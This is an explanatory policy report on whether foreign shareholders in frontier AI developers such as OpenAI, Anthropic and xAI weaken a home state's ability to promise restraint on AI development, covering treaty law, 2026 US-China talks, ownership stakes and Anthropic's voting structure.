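# Foreign Shareholders in Frontier AI Developers and a State's Power to Promise Restraint

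## What does a state promise when it promises restraint by private companies?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The leading American ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are owned by investors rather than the government. Foreign shareholders in American developers include SoftBank, a Japanese technology group; MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi; and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. GIC is a sovereign wealth fund, meaning that a government owns it, so its stake in effect makes another state a shareholder.

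Some politicians, researchers and executives want governments to agree to slow, limit or stop AI development. A restraint commitment is one state's promise to others to do this for development under its jurisdiction. It would normally come from a developer's home state, where the company is incorporated and has its main operations. An investor state is a foreign state whose government, funds or companies hold shares in the developer. The home state would be making a promise about companies that it does not own and whose value belongs partly to foreigners. Private ownership alone makes such a promise hard to keep, since a government may struggle to restrain a rich, well-connected company even if all its shareholders are citizens. The question here is whether foreign shareholders make it harder.

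No published work seems to argue directly that foreign ownership weakens a state's commitments on AI. The argument has to be put together from writing on foreign investment, treaty law and AI policy, most of which addresses other questions.

### From signature to penalty

A treaty binds the states that join it. If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting the size of AI models, the signature would not bind OpenAI or its shareholders. OpenAI would have to comply only once American law required it to.

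What a state owes depends on the wording of its promise. Under a promise of result, the state guarantees that nobody in its jurisdiction will train a model above a certain size. One secret training run would put it in breach, however hard it had tried to prevent the run. Under a promise of conduct, the state must pass adequate laws and enforce them diligently. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read the state's duty to "ensure" that the company complies as a duty of conduct. The state had to make the best possible efforts but did not have to guarantee success. On that reading, if a developer evaded a well-enforced ban through a foreign partner, its home state might not be in breach, even though the other parties would be no safer.

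Suppose the United States signed an agreement promising that no developer under its jurisdiction would train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Signing usually signals only an intention to join. If the agreement is a treaty under the US Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must approve it before the president can ratify it. Presidents also make agreements without that vote, under an existing statute or their own constitutional powers, and most American international agreements now take this form.

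Next, Congress would have to pass a domestic law forbidding training above the threshold, either outright or without a licence, and have an agency decide who gets a licence. The agency could then order a named company to stop a particular run. Inspectors would check whether it had stopped, for instance by examining records of chips and electricity use, visiting data centres and interviewing staff. If the company had carried on, the government would need penalties large enough to matter to a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, such as fines, loss of the licence, seizure of hardware or prosecution of executives.

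Foreign shareholders have no formal part in this process. The order goes to the company, and its directors must obey it whatever the owners prefer. A state's jurisdiction over a company generally depends on where the company is incorporated and where the activity takes place, not on the nationality of its shareholders. But the process can stall at any point. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the statute applying it to American companies in October 1998. For the eighteen months in between, the country had a treaty obligation to allow inspections of private chemical plants but no specific law for carrying them out.

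A state cannot offer such a delay as an excuse. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but its State Department has long treated much of it as customary law, which binds states without ratification. Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state may contest its consent to a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. Neither a deadlocked Congress nor an injunction won by a shareholder would qualify.

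Under American law, the United States can nonetheless owe other countries an obligation that its own courts will not enforce. A self-executing treaty becomes domestic law as soon as it enters into force. Other treaties bind the United States internationally but do not become domestic law until Congress legislates. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the Texan authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his conviction and those of some fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an international obligation, but held by six votes to three that it was not enforceable domestic law, because the treaties behind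 it were not self-executing. It also held that the president's memorandum could not make the ruling enforceable. Texas executed Medellín that August. In January 2009 the International Court found that the United States had breached the court's order to prevent the execution.

A limit on AI training would almost certainly need legislation too, because it would depend on criminal penalties and public money, and in the American system both come from Congress. A foreign government judging the value of an American promise should therefore examine the legislation behind it, because its main remedy for a serious breach is to suspend its own obligations, and by then a rival may already have trained the model.

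Older arms agreements mostly avoided this problem. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships. The limit was 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Private yards built many of these ships, but governments ordered, paid for and owned them. To comply, a government mainly had to cancel its own orders and scrap its own ships.

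### Authority, reach and will

A state can keep a promise about private companies only if the law allows it to give the order (authority), its officials can get at the people and computers the order concerns (reach), and it keeps the order in force when doing so becomes expensive or unpopular (will). It can have any one of these without the others. The general worry about foreign owners involves a different claim about each.

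The claim about authority is that foreign shareholders have legal rights that domestic ones lack, so an order that is lawful against a domestically owned company would be unlawful against a partly foreign-owned one. The most obvious source of such rights is investment treaties, many of which let a foreign investor claim compensation from a government before an international tribunal (investor-state arbitration). A citizen investing at home normally cannot do this. However, tribunals usually award money and leave the measure in place, so the claim that the state *may not* stop the company looks weak. A stronger claim is that stopping the company could cost the state more money, which bears on its will to act and belongs under that heading.

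One concern is that foreign ownership limits the home state's reach by giving a developer somewhere else to train its models. An investor state with cheap power, large data centres and no part in the agreement could host a training run that the home state had forbidden. It would not breach the agreement, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. But a developer can rent data centres abroad without having foreign shareholders, and may keep all its machines at home even if it has many. This concern needs evidence that foreign shareholding makes a move abroad likelier or easier than an ordinary commercial contract would.

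The US government is already concerned about computing capacity abroad. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country and announced penalties for those that try, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither measure was designed to support a restraint commitment, but an effective ban on data centres abroad would close off much of the route that the reach claim depends on.

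Foreign owners could affect a state's political will to impose restraint without anyone breaking a rule. An allied government with billions at stake can raise the matter with the president directly, or hint that other investments depend on the answer. Arbitration claims add to the expense of a halt. A home state that expects such pressure might promise less or write in exceptions before it signs. But domestic shareholders also have strong influence, because they vote and fund campaigns, and their pensions may fall with the share price. If part of the loss from a halt falls on people who do not vote in the home state, its politicians may find the halt easier to sustain. So it is unclear whether foreign ownership makes restraint easier or harder, and the answer probably differs between a passive fund with a small stake and a government on which the home state relies for bases or energy.

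In each case, the useful comparison is with the same company under wholly domestic ownership. That company could still train models in secret, lobby, and claim compensation on constitutional grounds. Foreign shareholders are responsible only for the problems they add to these.

### What governments and companies have promised so far

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had announced no limit on AI development. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a line of communication for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They match closely, except that Beijing's keeps the term AI and puts the next exchange "in" November, while Washington's puts it "by" November. Both describe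 an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The American text does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such dialogue must not drift "toward global governance".

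Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the talks should help prevent misunderstandings, spread good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU found no details of what these would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found China's record short and lacking in detail.

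Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. An unwritten agreement can bind states, but the Vienna Convention covers only written ones, and outsiders have no text against which to judge a breach. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns how the two governments use their own armed forces, so it is closer to the naval limits of 1922 than to a limit on private developers. Bessent said that it would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

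Inside the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page signed by Trump and executives of six companies. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies made the promise to their own government, so no other state can hold anyone to it. The accord covers how carefully companies build but does not limit what they build. Existing law may give it a little force.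 The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies and might look into a firm that advertised audits and then skipped them.

The newest proposals came from developers on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines federal legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators placed inside companies, and speed limits on the use of AI to build more capable AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline also includes government power to block models that testers judge unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Such a statute would give the US government much of the authority it needs to promise that companies will go slower, but not to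 promise that they will stop, which Amodei rejects as "both infeasible and undesirable". A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and would ban superintelligent AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards at each threshold, but does not say which public body would enforce them.

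Both companies have also restrained themselves voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Both have foreign shareholders, who evidently did not prevent a pause of weeks. A government-ordered halt with no end date would cause those shareholders far larger losses, so these episodes are poor evidence of how they would respond to one.

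AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, however, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House may not welcome one, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

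## Who are the foreign shareholders, and how large are their stakes?

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, and no other foreign investor is known to own as much of an American frontier developer. The other foreign shareholders whose current stakes are public hold roughly 1% or less. The stakes of most other foreign shareholders, including MGX, are unknown because private American companies do not have to publish a list of shareholders and investors rarely disclose their holdings voluntarily.

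The evidence varies in quality. Companies or investors disclosed some figures in filings or public statements. Journalists reported others, usually relying on unnamed people with access to the numbers. Often an investor's participation in a funding round is public but the sum it paid is unknown.

### Anthropic

Individuals supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. FTX collapsed that November. By early 2024 its stake was about 8% of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers had to sell it to repay customers.

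That sale gave a foreign government its first large block of Anthropic shares. In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate agreed to sell about two thirds of the holding for $884 million. The biggest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Most of the other buyers were American, including the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds but did not object to Mubadala. A few months earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at about $18 billion, so $500 million would have bought nearly 3% of it. It is unclear how much of that stake Mubadala still holds.

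Mubadala's payment for its Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic could have an Abu Dhabi state company as a shareholder without raising money in the Gulf. Anthropic at first declined to raise money there on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In a July 2025 staff memo obtained by Wired, Dario Amodei explained that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

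In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, with GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at $380 billion. GIC and the American firm Coatue led that round, with MGX as a co-lead investor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Financial Express (2026) also links the Qatari fund to that round, and Singh adds Temasek, Singapore's other state investment company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at $965 billion. MGX and GIC invested again, alongside the South Korean memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix.

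GIC's holding is the only one of these with a published size. GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic and owns about 1%, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The GIC executive Chris Emanuel has since confirmed that the fund took part in three funding rounds in under a year and is now one of Anthropic's largest investors (Chong, *IPO and beyond*). A 1% holder can be one of the largest because Anthropic has had more than 300 investors. Besides holding shares, GIC formed a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management in August to build data centres.

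### OpenAI

SoftBank, run by its founder Masayoshi Son, first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and led a much larger round in 2025. In February 2026 it joined Amazon and Nvidia in a round that Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) put at $110 billion. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). (Some accounts give a valuation of $730 billion, which excludes the new money.) SoftBank's total investment was due to reach about $65 billion by October, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), and SoftBank put the resulting stake at about 13%.

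At a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $111 billion. SoftBank's own shareholders are exposed to changes in that value. When reports emerged in June that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing, SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day.

MGX became an OpenAI shareholder in October 2024. The amount it invested is unknown, and OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares to the public must list its largest owners.

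### xAI and SpaceX

Gulf investors were prominent backers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, almost from the start. MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority took part in its $6 billion round of December 2024, but none disclosed how much it invested. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI.

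Some foreign investors became shareholders in xAI without choosing to invest in AI. Qatar's fund and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal had backed Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which he renamed X. In March 2025 xAI acquired X and gave X's shareholders xAI shares. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Twitter investors now own part of a company that trains frontier models and launches American military satellites.

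The merger valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026), so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. At that valuation, Humain's $3 billion investment was worth 1.2% of xAI and would have become 0.24% of SpaceX before later share issues. Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026) reports that Tesla, which put $2 billion into the same xAI round, received close to 19 million SpaceX shares. At that rate Humain would have about 28 million of SpaceX's 13.1 billion shares, or 0.2%, which is close to the first estimate.

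The Public Investment Fund has a larger holding under its own name. In August it owned 154.1 million SpaceX shares, about 1.1% of the company, worth $21.7 billion, according to Profile's *SpaceX раскрыла крупнейших инвесторов* (2026). It is not clear when the fund bought them or whether the total includes Humain's shares.

Some of SpaceX's foreign owners were harder to identify before it went public. ProPublica obtained a private investor list showing that a businessman with ties to Chinese military contractors and an entity linked to the Qatari royal family had both acquired stakes (ProPublica's *Chinese Investor With Military Links Secretly Acquired SpaceX IPO Stake* (2026)). SpaceX is a major defence contractor and has strong reasons to care who owns it. If such a stake could escape public notice there, the public lists of foreign investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are probably incomplete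 too.

### The record in one place

The table lists the main foreign holdings. Percentages marked "estimate" come from the arithmetic above or from the price paid. For xAI's investors, the percentage is their stake in SpaceX.

| Investor | Investor state | Type | Developer | Amount paid | Share of company | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | Listed technology group | OpenAI | About $65bn (reported) | About 13% (disclosed) | 2024 to October 2026 | The Decoder; SoftBank's statement |
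| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment company | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | From October 2024 | Semafor |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment company | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | February and May 2026 | Semafor; Bloomberg Law |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment company | xAI | Unknown | Unknown | From December 2024 | Semafor |
| Mubadala | United Arab Emirates | Sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | About $500m (disclosed) | Nearly 3% when bought (estimate); now unknown | March 2024 | FTX bankruptcy filing |
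| GIC | Singapore | Sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | Over $4.5bn (reported) | About 1% (reported) | September 2025 to May 2026 | The Business Times |
| Temasek | Singapore | State investment company | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | February 2026 | Singh |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | From September 2025 | Financial Express |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Sovereign wealth fund | xAI | Unknown | Unknown | From December 2024 | Semafor |
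| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | Sovereign wealth fund | xAI | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 | xAI's announcement |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | State-owned AI company | xAI | $3bn (disclosed) | About 0.2% (estimate) | February 2026 | Humain's announcement |
| Public Investment Fund | Saudi Arabia | Sovereign wealth fund | SpaceX | Unknown | About 1.1% (reported) | August 2026 | Profile |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Listed chipmaker | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | May 2026 | Singh |
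| TSMC | Taiwan | Listed chipmaker | Anthropic | $500m (disclosed) | 0.03% (estimate) | November 2026 | Financial Express |

### Who controls MGX

MGX is the only investor in the table with shares in all three developers. Abu Dhabi set it up to make this kind of investment and began planning it in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded the firm in 2024, and it is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets.

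Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, which builds data centres, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's biggest lender. He therefore oversees shares in three competing American developers, the computing company that might host their models, and a great deal of other capital that American firms would like to attract. This does not prove that he uses one position to serve another, but if the United States proposed a halt to training, he would be responsible for assessing its security consequences for the Emirates while chairing an investor that stood to lose money from it.

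The Public Investment Fund has a similar arrangement, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the Saudi government, chairs both the fund and Humain. Singapore's government keeps more distance from GIC. Ministers sit on the fund's board, but GIC says the government does not direct its individual investments. The chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have a different interest, because they make components on which AI models run, and a halt could cost them more in lost orders than in the value of their stakes.

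### What happens when a developer goes public

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June. It sold 555.6 million shares, about 4% of the total, at $135 each, which raised $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Musk kept 42% of the equity and a large majority of the votes.

Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest public offering on record. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), investors bought 980 million shares at $83, about 956 million from Anthropic and the rest from existing holders. The sale raised $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. TSMC, the only foreign company among them, bought $500 million. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day.

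OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. A confidential filing lets a company go through the regulator's review before it publishes its accounts. Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion. OpenAI has postponed the listing and now expects it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest in a larger sale fell short. It had raised about $11 billion by the start of December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). OpenAI must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so a fuller account of its ownership should appear next year.

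A company that lists its shares loses most of its power to choose its shareholders. A private company can usually refuse an investor, as Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. Since 19 November, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has been able to buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq like anyone else, unless a law prevents it.

SpaceX sought buyers abroad. Its *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) describes a block of shares set aside for small investors in Europe, and the company also registered its offering in Japan. Saudi, Kuwaiti and Qatari funds prepared bids, according to Zawya's *Gulf sovereign funds line up multibillion-dollar bids for SpaceX IPO*.

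Many future shareholders will own Anthropic through index funds, without having decided to buy it. These funds hold every company on a given list, in proportion to its size. The research firm Intropic expected them to account for up to 30% of Anthropic's offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A Norwegian or Japanese saver with a global index fund may already own a small part of Anthropic. Foreigners hold a little under a fifth of American shares overall, according to Federal Reserve data, and Anthropic's foreign ownership could move towards that figure over several years.

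Existing foreign investors can also sell their shares more easily, though they normally have to wait some months first. SpaceX's larger shareholders agreed not to sell for 366 days and most others for 180, with exceptions that allow some earlier sales, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing* (2026). GIC intends to keep its Anthropic shares.

American rules require disclosure of only some of the new owners. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report, and the company must name holders of that size in its prospectus. SpaceX's filing named the American firm Valor Equity Partners, with 7.3%. At Anthropic's first closing price, 5% of the company was worth about $65 billion, so a foreign government could own $60 billion of its shares without triggering the rule. The rule does not cover non-voting shares.

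A second rule covers some smaller holdings. Professional investment managers, including many foreign ones, must publish their holdings every quarter if they have at least $100 million in listed American shares. The Public Investment Fund files these reports, which may be how its SpaceX shares became known. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. Listing may widen foreign ownership, but these reports could show how large some sovereign funds' stakes are, though they name only the manager and not the people whose money it manages.

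### How much of Anthropic do foreigners own?

Of the three companies, Anthropic's foreign ownership is the easiest to estimate, because it has published more about its shareholders than OpenAI and its shares are not combined with those of a rocket company. The calculation below classifies holders by where they are based. It ignores indirect ownership, such as a foreigner's shares in Amazon or a Gulf fund's investment in a Californian venture firm.

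Anthropic has about 13.4 billion existing shares, or about 18.1 billion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The lower figure is the $1.3 trillion value of existing shares at the first close divided by the closing price of $97.17, both reported in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The higher figure is the fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion divided by the offer price of $83, both reported in UA.News' *Singapore’s GIC intends to retain investment in AI company Anthropic* (2026).

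For a lower bound, count only foreign holdings with a published value:

- GIC: $15 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion = 1.0%
- TSMC: $0.5 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion = 0.03%

The documented minimum is therefore about 1%. The actual figure is certainly higher, because this minimum counts the stakes of MGX, Mubadala, Temasek, Qatar's fund, Samsung and SK Hynix as zero.

Foreigners own at most what remains after subtracting the American holdings whose size is published. Anthropic's filing gives Amazon 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the offering. If those are percentages of existing shares, the two companies' fully diluted share is smaller, and subtracting the smaller figure keeps the upper bound from being too low. Percentage stakes from before the listing also shrink by about 7%, because Anthropic issued roughly 1.27 billion new shares.

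| American holders | Calculation | Share, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | 28.4% × 13.4bn ÷ 18.1bn | 21.0% |
| The seven founders | About $150bn ÷ $1.5tn | 10.0% |
| Iconiq, Menlo Ventures and Spark Capital | ($17bn + $14bn + $7bn) ÷ $965bn × 0.93 | 3.7% |
| Sequoia and Eric Schmidt | (1% + 1%) × 0.93 | 1.9% |
| Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | $15.5bn ÷ $1.5tn | 1.0% |
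| Total | | 37.6% |

Foreigners could therefore own at most about 62%, but their actual share is certainly far lower. The 62% also includes the shares of thousands of employees, most of them in the United States, and those of American mutual funds and venture firms whose exact stakes are not public.

The funding rounds narrow the range. Assuming that each valuation included the new money, investors bought about 7.1% of Anthropic for $13 billion in September 2025, 7.9% for $30 billion in February, and 6.7% for $65 billion in May. Later share sales diluted those stakes to about 19% in total, and the November offering added another 5.4%. Foreigners could therefore hold at most about 24% from these four sales. Their actual share is lower, because American firms led or helped lead each private round and Amazon put $5 billion into the last one. Foreigners also own shares from other sources, such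 as Mubadala's purchase from FTX. A total of around 10% seems plausible, though 5% or 20% would not be surprising.

On that estimate, a halt that destroyed much of Anthropic's value would hurt Americans far more than foreigners. OpenAI's foreign share is probably higher, since SoftBank alone holds 13%, before counting MGX or any other foreign investor. SoftBank's stake is also concentrated, and its chairman can call the White House, whereas a foreign saver with a few Anthropic shares in an index fund may not know she owns them.

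## How much say do foreign shareholders have over what a developer builds?

A shareholder's economic stake is its share of the company's value, and its voting power is its share of the votes. At Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, the two differ so much that a foreign fund can own billions of dollars of stock and have almost no say in how the company is run. Most domestic investors also have almost no say.

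### From a share to a decision

In an American company, the board of directors is in charge and appoints the executives who decide what to build. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on rare events such as a merger or a change to the charter, the document that sets out the company's structure. They do not vote on whether to train a model, so their votes affect research only if they can change who sits on the board. Even then, a director owes legal duties to the company, not to the shareholder who backed her.

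A large investor in a private company can negotiate for more influence than its votes would give it, such as the right to appoint a director, or an observer who attends board meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition regulators were examining the relationship. No sovereign wealth fund has disclosed a seat of either kind at any of the three developers.

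Investors in private funding rounds also tend to get vetoes over a few events that could reduce the value of their shares, such as a sale of the company or an issue of new shares that rank ahead of theirs. They usually exercise these vetoes as a group and normally lose them when the company lists. These vetoes could block a merger but would not cover the size of a training run.

Investors get access to technical information mostly through commercial contracts. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on the deals that three American companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that some of the three had gained access to sensitive technical and business information, and rights to be consulted on certain decisions. An ordinary shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect corporate records such as board minutes if it has a proper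 purpose, but that right does not cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The company has five classes of common stock, and only two carry any claim on its value.

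| Class | Main holders | Economic stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company formed by the founders | None | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
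| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, was set up to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its chair is the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, and its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

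The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and it does not set strategy. But it could replace its four directors with people willing to dismiss him, so it has more power than any investor over who runs the company.

Class F is a single share owned by Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide how 50.1% of the votes go, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, Class F gains enough votes to stay at 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which examined the final prospectus.

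Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The newsletter thezvi concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Class E exists partly for such votes. A fund like GIC probably has less influence over the trust now than it did when the company was private and the fund could have joined a coalition of investors.

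### What can 1% of the votes decide?

A foreign fund that owned 1% of Anthropic's Class A shares would hold about 77 million shares, worth about $7.5 billion at the first day's closing price. Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*) make up 33.9% of that class (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*), so there are about 5.7 billion Class N shares. Subtracting these from the 13.4 billion existing shares leaves about 7.7 billion Class A shares.

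Assume that the question is a general one put to all voting shareholders, that everyone votes, and that Founder LLC's members have agreed on an instruction. The Class F share has 50.1% of the votes, which leaves 49.9% for Class A:

1% × 49.9% = 0.499%

The fund has about half a per cent of the vote, estimated by halving its share of Class A. This method fits the prospectus figures for the founders, who each have about 3.2% of Class A after the offering and 1.6% of total voting power from those shares, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

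Under these assumptions, Founder LLC has a majority before anyone else votes, and its share of the votes cast rises further if some Class A holders don't vote. No vote is therefore close enough for the fund's half a per cent to change the result.

Much larger foreign holdings would not change the result. The founders' Class A shares add about 11% of the vote (seven times 1.6%), which leaves less than 39% for everyone else. If foreign investors bought all the remaining shares and voted as a bloc, the single Class F share would still outvote them, so the uncertainty over how much of Anthropic foreigners own does not matter here.

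GIC's share of the votes is slightly smaller than its share of the company. At the offer price, its reported $15 billion holding was about 181 million shares, or about 1.35% of the existing shares. The 1% figure also counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If all of GIC's shares are Class A, it has about 2.3% of that class and 1.2% of the general vote. The gap would be wider if Amazon and Google, which have far bigger stakes, held voting shares. TSMC has no general vote because its shares are non-voting.

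The table shows what happens to the 1% holder when the assumptions change.

| Decision | Who decides | Weight of 1% of Class A |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start or stop a training run | Executives and the board | None |
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | None |
| The other three directors, or a merger | Class F and Class A | 0.499%, and Founder LLC has a majority |
| The same, when Founder LLC has no agreed instruction | Class F generally follows the split among Class A voters | 1% |
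| A charter change that harms Class A in particular | Class A, as well as the general vote | 1% of the class vote |
| The three directors, after Class F ends | Class A | 1% |

The fourth row applies when the founders cannot form a majority. The seven members cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but they could if one abstained or left. Class F votes would then generally follow the pattern of Class A votes, provided enough holders had voted. The fund's 1% would decide the outcome only if the other 99% split almost evenly.

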